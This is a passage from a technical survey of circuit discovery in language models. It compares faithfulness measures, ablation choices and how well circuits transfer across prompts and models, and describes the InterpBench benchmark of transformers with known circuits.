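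For IOI, the logit difference agrees with Q most often of the three measures under resampling and least often under zero ablation. For Greater-Than under zero ablation, it does much better than KL divergence (24.6% against 53.4%), so no measure is the safest for every task. The two measures disagree partly because KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model, while the logit difference as used here only rewards a bigger margin for the right answer, and researchers use "faithfulness" in both senses.

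### Circuits from four discovery methods

Hand-edited circuits may not resemble the ones researchers choose between, so Geng and colleagues ran a second experiment with EAP, EAP-IG and two other methods, ACDC and Edge-SP. ACDC goes through the model's edges and removes those that barely change the output when patched. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Each method ran 30 times on each of the 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits.

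On the four pretrained-model tasks, with resampling and KL divergence, the rate of misranking two circuits from the same method was 13.2% for Edge-SP, 15.9% for EAP, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. With zero ablation, all four rates were between 37% and 45%. Nearly all of EAP-IG's circuits for IOI and Greater-Than reproduce the model well, and nearly equal circuits are easy to misrank, so its high rate under resampling does not make it a bad method.

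The average Q of each method's circuits is more useful for comparing the methods themselves.

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Greater-Than | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Docstring | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronym | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |

The order of real methods changes with the task here. Edge-SP ranks first on Greater-Than and last on IOI, in the same model and by nearly the same criterion. It scores 4 points higher than EAP on Greater-Than and 5 points lower on IOI. This is some evidence that no single ranking holds for every task-model pair, but the result depends on the limits Geng and colleagues set (30 minutes per run, and at most 300 training steps for Edge-SP). A longer run might have helped Edge-SP on IOI.

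### How bad are the misrankings?

Many of the misrankings under resampling are small. For the hand-edited circuits in pretrained models, the median loss in Q was 1 percentage point, and only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. With 100 test prompts and three resampled versions of each, a circuit that agrees with the model 95% of the time has a standard error of about 1 to 2 points. Testing both circuits on the same prompts reduces the error in the difference between them, but a gap of 1 point could still easily be due to chance. Under zero ablation, the median loss was 14 points and about two thirds of the misranked pairs lost at least 5, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

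A more serious limit is that Q is itself an intervention score. Geng and colleagues compute it by ablating everything outside the circuit with resampling and looking at the model's answer. The jump on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation often disagrees with resampling about which circuit is better, but not that resampling is right. If Q had used zero ablation, resampling would probably have looked like the unreliable test. Researchers also used resampling to find the published Greater-Than circuit, so by Miller and colleagues' argument, zero ablation tests that circuit under conditions it wasn't selected for.

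F and Q can disagree even under the same ablation, because Q counts only the top answer. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 51% and "John" 49%, one circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 99% and 1%. The first circuit has a far better F (a KL divergence of 0.0008, against about 1.6 for the second), but its top answer is wrong. The second has the right top answer but gives it a much higher probability than the model does. Which circuit is better depends on whether an explanation should match the model's probabilities or only its top answer.

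Two results give some reason to trust Q. The known circuits in the ten InterpBench tasks score between 97.3% and 100%, and average Q on IOI falls steadily from 99% to 48% as more of the published circuit is removed. The evidence from Docstring is weaker because the published circuit matches only 34% of the model's answers. Geng and colleagues also accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism the model uses.

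They propose an explanation for the misrankings, which they call context distortion. When a test replaces the signals outside a circuit, the parts inside it receive unusual inputs, and the circuit may score well because it works on those inputs rather than because the full model relies on it. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods' circuits, all with a gap in Q of at least 0.5 points and the same wrong order on both sets of prompts. They then restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded connections. In 96 cases, they found a set of connections whose restoration put the two circuits in the right order, and the correction held on prompts they had not used to find it. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough.

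This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the order, but weaker evidence that they distort an otherwise correct order, because the search made up to 50 attempts for each pair. A useful comparison would be how often the same search could turn a correct order into a wrong one. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues treat restoration as a diagnostic and do not propose it as a new score.

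### What a task has to specify

To compare methods on a task, its definition has to fix the ablation and the level of detail at which the test keeps or removes parts of the model, as well as the prompts, counterfactual inputs and measure. Two papers on IOI in GPT-2 Small can differ on all five.

| | Wang and colleagues | Geng and colleagues, main test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 15 templates, with the names in either order | One order of the names |
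| Counterfactual inputs | Sentences with three unrelated names | Three other prompts for each prompt |
| Ablation | Mean | Resampling, mean and zero |
| Measure | Average logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
| Level of detail | Heads at chosen token positions | Edges |

Some of these choices should match how the circuit's discoverers described it. Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit is a set of edges, and using its token positions if it specifies them. The other choices depend on the research question. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 Small picks between two names should use mean or resample ablation, and one who also wants to know why it produces a name at all should use zero ablation. A benchmark has to make the same choices for every method it compares, as Mueller and colleagues do by fixing the counterfactual inputs for each of their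 tasks.

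## Whether results carry over to other prompts and other models

Fixing every detail of a test makes two scores comparable, but it also limits what the scores cover. Applying a result elsewhere requires knowing whether the model uses the same mechanism on other prompts, and whether other models use it too. Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this, partly because some compare the edges of circuits and others compare what the circuits do.

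Two circuits can differ in structure, meaning they contain different edges, or in mechanism, meaning they compute the answer in different ways. Researchers usually measure structural similarity by edge overlap (the Jaccard index), which is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. To look for a difference in mechanism, researchers can run a transfer test, in which they find a circuit on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another.

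### Variants of one task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made both comparisons on IOI, addition, completing repeated sequences, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt gives facts such as "the key is in box D and the rose is in box C", and the model has to output what box D contains. They wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity (three people instead of two) or the subject matter (single letters instead of names). For each variant, they used EAP-IG to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. The models were GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

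A circuit passed the transfer test if it was as faithful on the other variant's prompts as that variant's own circuit was, within sampling error. The table counts pairs of variants.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

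Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs, but 101 of those pairs come from entity binding, so the overall result mostly reflects that task. On repeated sequences, every circuit transferred.

One-way transfer is weak evidence for different mechanisms. In Llama, a circuit for adding three numbers was faithful on sums of two, but a circuit for adding two numbers was not faithful on sums of three. The model may use the same mechanism for both, with an extra step for the longer sum. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, 5% of the total, are better evidence.

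The position of the item in the list also matters. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Edge overlap between circuits also fell with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and the eighth. The mechanism plausibly differs between positions, because earlier work cited by Rai and colleagues found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding.

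Edge overlap is generally a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was nearly the same when both circuits transferred (0.54) as when only one did (0.55), and it was lower when neither did (0.45).

High faithfulness doesn't show that a task has a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues also deliberately mixed addition and entity binding prompts and searched for one circuit in Llama on the combined set. All three circuits below have the same number of edges.

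| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 28% of the edges are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. EAP-IG had mostly combined two circuits, and the faithfulness scores did not show this. The same could happen with a benchmark task whose prompts require several mechanisms.

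As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the edges that matter for each one and finding one circuit per group. Their clustering method mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. For the other pairs, the circuits it produced were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

### Wording, sampling and settings

Circuits also change when researchers repeat what looks like the same experiment. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate three kinds of variance:

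- resampling variance, where a new batch of prompts from the same source gives a different circuit
- rephrasing variance, where a new wording gives a different circuit
- sample-wise variance, where one circuit's score varies widely from prompt to prompt.

They consider sample-wise variance mostly harmless. On one prompt, the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but that of a larger circuit was off by about 80. Scores this far off tend to occur on prompts where the full model barely prefers one answer, which makes the faithfulness ratio unstable. The raw gap between circuit and model is usually smaller on these prompts.

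Resampling variance comes partly from the method. EAP-IG weights the gradient at each step equally, but an activation may change little in one step and a lot in the next. Suppose it rises by 0.1 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 10, and by 0.9 in the second, where the gradient is 0. The output changes by 10 × 0.1, or 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 1 by the average gradient of 5 and gets 5. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies each gradient by the rise in its own step and gets 1. On three tasks and four models, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's when the prompts were resampled.

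Variance from rephrasing is harder to remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts, such as "The book on the table", after which the model should prefer a singular verb. The circuits formed two groups according to sentence template, overlapping a lot within each group and almost not at all between them. Circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also depended on the template. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every possible wording.

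That conclusion is stronger than their evidence, which is mainly structural. Two circuits with no edges in common could still work on each other's prompts. Wu and colleagues do describe one failure of transfer. They patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs, but on another prompt the patch encouraged singular verbs.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) got a seemingly opposite result for wording. They ran EAP-IG on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from paraphrased prompts had an average edge overlap of 0.80, compared with 0.56 for circuits from resampled datasets.

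These averages do not show that wording matters less than sampling. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, the task Wu and colleagues used to illustrate the split between templates, so the two averages cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues also resampled with replacement, so each sample left out about 37% of the prompts and repeated others.

Some of the variation occurs because the model responds differently to different prompts. When Méloux and colleagues patched edges exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean effect. With the EAP estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

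They also compared seven settings of EAP and related methods in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. On IOI, the overlap with the most typical circuit fell as low as 0.071, but the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, so this means one shared edge out of 14. All seven circuits also disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, so they are poor evidence about its mechanism. The Greater-Than results are more informative, because a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 shared only 3 edges, yet each gave the full model's answer on about 80% of the prompts.

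### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether circuits with different edges do the same computation. The main task is copying, so after a sequence like A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. The prompts consist of random words, and the conditions differ only in how common those words are. Four conditions each use words from one frequency band, and a fifth, the control, samples words according to their natural frequency. The researchers ran ACDC on three independent datasets per condition in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

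Word frequency seems to explain little of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words. Circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.76 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest, and two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 more.

The transfer test had three steps.

1. Take the core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions.
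2. Add the edges that appear for one band only.
3. Measure how much this improves accuracy on that band and on the other conditions.

The added edges helped almost as much on other bands as on their own, which suggests that they do little specifically for rare words. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on their own band. The remaining difference was statistically significant with resampling but not with mean ablation.

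In the interchange test, the researchers ran each model on a prompt from one band and copied the hidden vector at the last position into a run on a prompt from another band. If the model stores the answer in the same format for both bands, it should now give the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

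This test is weaker evidence than the transfer test. In all four of those models, the best layer was one of the last four layers, where the vector may already contain the finished answer. Exchanging finished answers would work even if the model had computed them in different ways.

To check that their transfer test could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model must copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used attention heads for copying and MLP layers for recall. In these models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and the overlap between circuits for the two rules was 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. The transfer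 test can therefore detect a difference this large, but it could still miss a subtler one, such as two bands that use the same edge at different token positions.

### Why the shared core shrinks

In larger models, the circuits have fewer edges in common, but the edges specific to one band transfer at least as well.

| Pythia model | Share of edges found in all five conditions | Accuracy of the core alone, relative to the full circuit | Gain on other conditions, relative to the same band |
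|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. When several edges can do the same job, ACDC can remove all but one, and tiny differences between the prompts determine which one stays. Suppose either edge X or edge Y is enough for one step, and ACDC keeps one of them at random. All five circuits then keep the same edge only one time in 16, so usually neither edge is in the core, even though every circuit can still do the step.

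One of the two edges must still appear in at least three of the five circuits, so a looser core of edges found in three or more circuits would keep the step. In the four larger models, this looser core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit.

The explanation fits the results well, but it isn't proven. Noise in ACDC's search would also shrink the strict core, and five models are too few to separate the effect of model size from the effects of other differences between them.

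A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with 94% to 99% of the gain carrying over to other frequency bands. This is compatible with the two groups of circuits that Wu and colleagues found on the same task, because every prompt in this experiment had the same sentence pattern. The mechanism seems to stay the same when only the words in a fixed pattern change, but it sometimes changes when the pattern changes or the question is about a different item.

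### From a small model to a larger one

Two models have different components, so only the algorithm could carry over from one to the other. In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues studied how the circuits for IOI and for naming the next item in a series changed during training in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the algorithms stayed stable while the heads that carried them out changed. This is early evidence for consistency, but it covers only one family of models, all trained on the same data.

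Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's. They begin with a list s of importance scores, one for each of the 528 attention heads and MLP layers in a Llama-3 model with 1 billion parameters. A learned table of weights W turns these into scores for the 700 components of the 3-billion-parameter model:

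ŝ = sW

A standard function converts each predicted score into a number m between 0 and 1, which controls how much of a component's original activation to keep:

new activation = m × original + (1 − m) × counterfactual

They train W so that the larger model still gives its normal output with as little of the original activation as possible. To test W on one task, they train it on the other five. The table gives the average faithfulness across circuit sizes. A random W scores 0.25 on every task.

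| Task | Scoring the larger model directly | Predicting from the smaller model | Control: smaller model's scores scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Easy science questions | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Hard science questions | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

The prediction beats direct scoring on four of the six tasks, but on three of those four, direct scoring is easy to beat because it does hardly better than a random W. The control is a more useful comparison. Scrambling the smaller model's scores makes the prediction worse on every task, which shows that those scores contain information about the larger model.

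The results for arithmetic and science probably overstate how general the mapping is, because the training tasks include similar ones. When Shao and colleagues test it on addition, for example, they include subtraction in the training tasks. None of the other five tasks closely resembles IOI, and the gain over the scrambled control on IOI is only 0.03. They also report weaker transfer between models that differ more in size, and much weaker transfer in the Qwen-2.5 family.

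### What two code models have in common

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops, he wrote many prompts that contain the construct but vary everything else. He kept the neurons that were active on all of these prompts, then removed those that were also active when the keyword appeared only as text, for example in a comment. The share that remained measures how much of the model's activity is specific to the construct.

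The constructs ranked similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). But the most construct-specific activity was around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that the task largely determines what a model represents, but that the layers where this happens depend on the model.

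The evidence for agreement on "what" is weaker than it first appears. Wilam argues that constructs with ambiguous keywords get low scores. Both models received the same keywords, so the constructs could rank similarly in both even if the models process them differently. His "circuits" are also sets of active neurons, not connected components found by patching, so the result cannot show that the models run the same algorithm.

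Because the layers differ between the two models, a benchmark should let each method choose the layer separately in each model. If it made DAS search for a variable at layer 18 in both, DAS might do well in Qwen and badly in DeepSeek because of the layer rather than the method.

### A circuit can carry over when a ranking does not

One reason for fixing the task and the model was that models may solve the same task by different mechanisms. Mechanisms do sometimes vary between prompts for the same task, and probably between models, but different edges or layers aren't enough to show a different mechanism. A new model or set of prompts also doesn't always bring a new mechanism. The transfer test found no difference in how Pythia copies rare and common words, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama provides useful information about the larger one.

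Whether a ranking of methods carries over is a separate question from whether a circuit or algorithm does. Two models could use the same algorithm but have different numbers of backup routes, which might favour different search methods. Conversely, CEAP was at least as stable as EAP-IG in all four models that Wu and colleagues tested, even though circuits within a single model varied with the template.

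Bayat Makou and colleagues provide a small test of whether a ranking carries over. They compared ACDC and EAP-IG on the copying task, giving EAP-IG the same number of edges as ACDC kept.

| Pythia model | Accuracy of ACDC circuits | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 410M | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 1B | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 |

ACDC outperforms EAP-IG on one task in all five sizes of Pythia, even when EAP-IG gets 1.5 to 5 times as many edges. But in GPT-2 Small, Geng and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's answers more often than ACDC's on both IOI and Greater-Than. The two studies also used different measures and rules for circuit size, so the reversal may not come from the task or the model alone. Separating these causes would require running both methods on several tasks in several models under the same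 rules.

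## InterpBench: models whose circuits are known in advance

Running ACDC and EAP-IG on more tasks and models would show which method finds more faithful circuits, but not which finds the edges a model really uses, because nobody knows those edges in an ordinarily trained model. Researchers have often used circuits found by hand as a substitute, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) show in *InterpBench* why this is risky. They ran GPT-2 Small on 10,000 IOI prompts, replaced one component at a time with its value on another prompt, and measured how often the answer changed. Some components outside Wang and colleagues' circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues didn't classify that layer as in or out of the circuit.

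InterpBench is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues built around circuits chosen in advance. For each model except the IOI one, they compiled a short program into the weights of a transformer, then trained a second transformer to do the same computation with more natural weights.

### From a program to a transformer

The programs are written in RASP, a language that *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced to describe what transformers can compute. RASP has two main kinds of operation. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Select-aggregate operations choose which positions to read from and average their values, as an attention head does. A program therefore gives a good idea of the layers and heads a transformer needs to run it.

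One simple program computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0, then averages the marks up to the current position. On the input "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Miller and colleagues used this program to show that different ablations define different circuits.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
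| Character | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The compiler is Tracr. As Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, explain, it works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
2. List the values that each operation can produce.
3. Turn each operation into an MLP block or an attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers.
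5. Give each variable its own part of the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

For this program, one MLP layer computes the marks and one attention head in the next layer averages them. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the average. Tracr's models always alternate attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so this one also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP layer at the end that do nothing.

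A compiled model's circuit is known with certainty, but the model is very unlike a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction in the residual stream. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need and much wider hidden vectors than usual. A method could do well on such a model just because the unused parts are easy to rule out. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC usually recovers circuits at least as well in compiled models as in their more natural replacements.

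### Training the replacement

The replacement model has up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled model usually has one or two. Gupta and colleagues assign each head in the program's circuit to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the replacement, which leaves the other heads spare.

InterpBench then trains the new model with strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which penalises three kinds of error. The table shows the output each part of the training requires for the program above when the input is "xacx" and the replacement activations come from "axxx".

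| What training checks | Intervention | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | None | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 |
| Circuit components | Replace the output of the MLP layer that computes the marks | 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 |
| Spare components | Replace the output of a spare head | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.50 |

In the middle row, the marks now come from "axxx", so the model must average 0, 1, 1 and 1. The compiled model gives the same result under the same replacement.

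An older method, interchange intervention training, lacks the check on spare components. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that has to compute 3x + 2. Suppose one component computes this correctly, while one spare component adds x and another subtracts it. The model's answers are always right, and the component in the circuit behaves as it should. But if x is 1 and a researcher replaces the output of the adding component with its value for x = 4, the answer changes from 5 to 8. A circuit discovery method that reported the adding component would be marked wrong, even though that component does affect the output. When Gupta and colleagues trained models without the extra check, spare components often affected the output.

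InterpBench trained the 16 models in its main evaluation until both kinds of replacement gave the required output every time on validation data. But this training replaced only one spare component at a time, so one spare component could still compensate for another. For models added later, InterpBench replaced a random half of the spare components together, which discourages such compensation.

### How certain is the answer key?

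The 16 models were trained so that replacing a component outside the circuit with its value on another input wouldn't change the output, and it almost never does. Mean ablation of single components gives nearly the same result, but zero ablation doesn't. In one model, setting the median component outside the circuit to zero changes 75% of outputs. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

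Ablating everything outside the circuit at once is a harder test. With mean ablation, accuracy on the 14 tasks with discrete answers ranges from 63% to 100%. On the program that computes the share of "x", accuracy is zero if an output has to be within 0.05 of the original. It rises to 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, which is large for an output between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops to the unusual activations caused by ablating many components together.

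The known circuits therefore depend partly on the ablation. This is consistent with the high misranking rates that Geng and colleagues found on some InterpBench tasks under zero ablation.

InterpBench's weights are much more like those of an ordinarily trained model than Tracr's are. For the share-of-"x" program, the KL divergence from the trained model's weight distribution is 0.16 for InterpBench and 6.87 for Tracr. The ordinarily trained model is a small transformer trained on the same task, so this doesn't show that InterpBench models resemble language models.

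### Scoring a method against a known circuit

When the circuit is known, researchers can measure a method's precision, the share of the edges it finds that belong to the circuit, and its recall, the share of the circuit's edges that it finds. Both depend on how many edges the method keeps. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) scores the method's whole ranking of edges, so researchers don't have to choose one circuit size. It is the probability that a random edge from the circuit ranks above a random edge from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

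Suppose a method ranks five edges A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and only A and C are in the circuit. A ranks above all three wrong edges and C above two of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the method keeps the top two edges, precision and recall are both 0.5.

These scores need no ablation at evaluation time, and a circuit can't score well just because it reproduces the model's answers by another route.

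### Five methods on sixteen tasks

Gupta and colleagues wrote 26 of the programs with GPT-4's help and took 59 from the TracrBench collection. The 16 tasks in their evaluation include counting words by length, removing repeated words, and detecting spam from keywords. They compared ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG, Edge-SP and Node-SP. Node-SP works like Edge-SP but keeps or removes whole components.

ACDC performed slightly better. The middle column below gives the probability that a random ACDC score beats a random score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

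| Method compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.099 |
| Edge-SP | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Node-SP | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |

ACDC clearly beats Node-SP and EAP. Its advantage over Edge-SP is statistically significant but very small. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but finding no significant difference across 16 tasks is not enough to establish that. The ranking also varies by task. When the task is to classify each word by whether it has an odd or even number of letters, every method except EAP beats ACDC.

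Conmy and colleagues had earlier compared ACDC and Node-SP on a few tasks and found them about equally good. Using more tasks with known answers helped to separate them. EAP's last place is harder to interpret, because Syed and colleagues had found that EAP is better than ACDC at recovering circuits found by hand. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to pass every intervention. EAP relies on those gradients, so the training method may have put it at a disadvantage.

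### Does the order hold in ordinary models?

InterpBench models are tiny, and each runs a single algorithm. The IOI model has 6 layers with 4 heads each and hidden vectors of 64 numbers. Gupta and colleagues did not test SAEs, because the models have too few features for a meaningful result. They still regard InterpBench as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails here won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model.

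Mueller and colleagues provide some evidence against this view. For *MIB*, they spent 70 hours training their own IOI model of the same size, with a simplified version of Wang and colleagues' circuit as the answer key. The table gives some of the AUROC scores.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP with counterfactual ablation | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
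| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

EAP-IG-inputs is Hanna and colleagues' original version. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations inside the model instead of the inputs.

Exact patching scores below random, although it found the most faithful circuits for IOI in GPT-2 Small, narrowly ahead of EAP. The low score is especially odd because EAP is only a fast estimate of what exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suggest two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. Exact patching also tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of ablating many edges together, for instance when one edge can compensate for the loss of another.

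Neither explanation is complete. Using fewer examples adds noise, which should pull AUROC towards 0.5, but the score is 0.28, so something systematic seems to push the circuit's edges down the ranking. EAP also scores each edge separately and still reaches 0.73. Mueller and colleagues point out that uniform gradient sampling, which considers many edges at once, isn't the best method either.

The reversal also may not come from the way the model was made, since exact patching did badly on IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B too, which was trained ordinarily. The measure differs as well, because the correct circuit in GPT-2 Small isn't known and Mueller and colleagues had to score faithfulness there. Small gaps in the table mean little, because it covers one model and even random scores differed from their expected 0.5 by 0.06.

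### Learning from known circuits

Known circuits can also be used to train a circuit-finding method. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network (one that takes a graph as input and passes information between its connected parts) on the known circuits of some task-model pairs, then used it to score the edges of other pairs. ACDC and EAP, by contrast, start from scratch on each pair.

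InterpBench turned out to have too little variety for this.

| Step | Pairs |
|---|---|
| InterpBench pairs based on programs | 84 |
| Remove a defective model | −1 |
| Remove pairs with the same circuit as one of 8 pairs kept | −48 |
| Remove pairs too closely related to a test pair | −2 |
| Add new pairs | +8 |
| Total | 41 |

More than half of the pairs duplicate another pair's circuit. A likely reason is that many programs, such as squaring, cubing or taking the sine of each number, change each position separately and need only an MLP layer. Averaging over all 86 models would therefore give a few simple circuits a lot of weight.

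To get new pairs, Tan and colleagues tried 30 more TracrBench programs and kept 8. For 21 of the others, the trained transformer failed to reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and the remaining one took too long to compile. If the failures were mostly harder programs, then known-circuit benchmarks over-represent tasks that are easy to train.

They split the 41 pairs into 25 for training and 16 for testing. To keep near-copies of test pairs out of training, they grouped pairs that matched on any of five checks:

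- the same program apart from names and constants
- the same program structure
- provably identical behaviour
- the same circuit
- circuits of the same shape, with components in the same roles.

Each group is entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The 25 training pairs come from only 7 groups, while the 16 test pairs all come from different groups. Some test models are much larger, with up to 1,520 edges compared with 262 in training.

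On the test pairs, the graph network had a median AUROC of 0.946. Without the connections that pass information between edges, it reached 0.926, so most of its performance comes from the features of each edge. A second new method, which adapts a tool for explaining graph networks and needs no known circuits, reached 0.950. EAP-IG had a higher median than either method.

A method can have a high AUROC and still find a poor circuit. The median known circuit contains 5.7% of its model's edges, or 57 edges out of 1,000. If a method ranked 50 wrong edges first and then all 57 right ones, its AUROC would be 0.95, but only 7 of its top 57 edges would be right. When Tan and colleagues limited each method to at most as many edges as the known circuit has, the graph network's median precision was 0.53 and its median recall was 0.46. ACDC and EAP did better on both, despite slightly lower AUROC.

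Ranking the methods by faithfulness on the same test pairs gives yet another order. The graph network beats Node-SP on AUROC, but Node-SP's circuits reproduce the model's behaviour better. The difference in measure may therefore partly explain exact patching's reversal.

The ranking of methods even depends on how AUROC is calculated. Tan and colleagues computed it from circuits of ten fixed sizes, as Mueller and colleagues do for faithfulness. When they used every available threshold instead, ACDC had the highest median. EAP also ranked very differently than in Gupta and colleagues' comparison, where it was clearly last, although 15 of the 16 test pairs come from InterpBench. Tan and colleagues used a different selection of pairs, and they used validation data to choose whether to rank each method's edges by signed or absolute scores. Either change could have helped EAP.

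## CausalGym, RAVEL, SAEBench and AxBench: fixing one kind of task or one kind of method

Ordinary language models have no answer key like InterpBench's, so researchers who compare methods on them need another standard. Four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 each standardise one part of the problem: CausalGym covers grammar, RAVEL covers facts about entities, SAEBench covers the scoring of SAEs, and AxBench covers control over a model's output. All four evaluate methods that find concepts rather than circuits.

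### CausalGym: grammar tasks in one family of models

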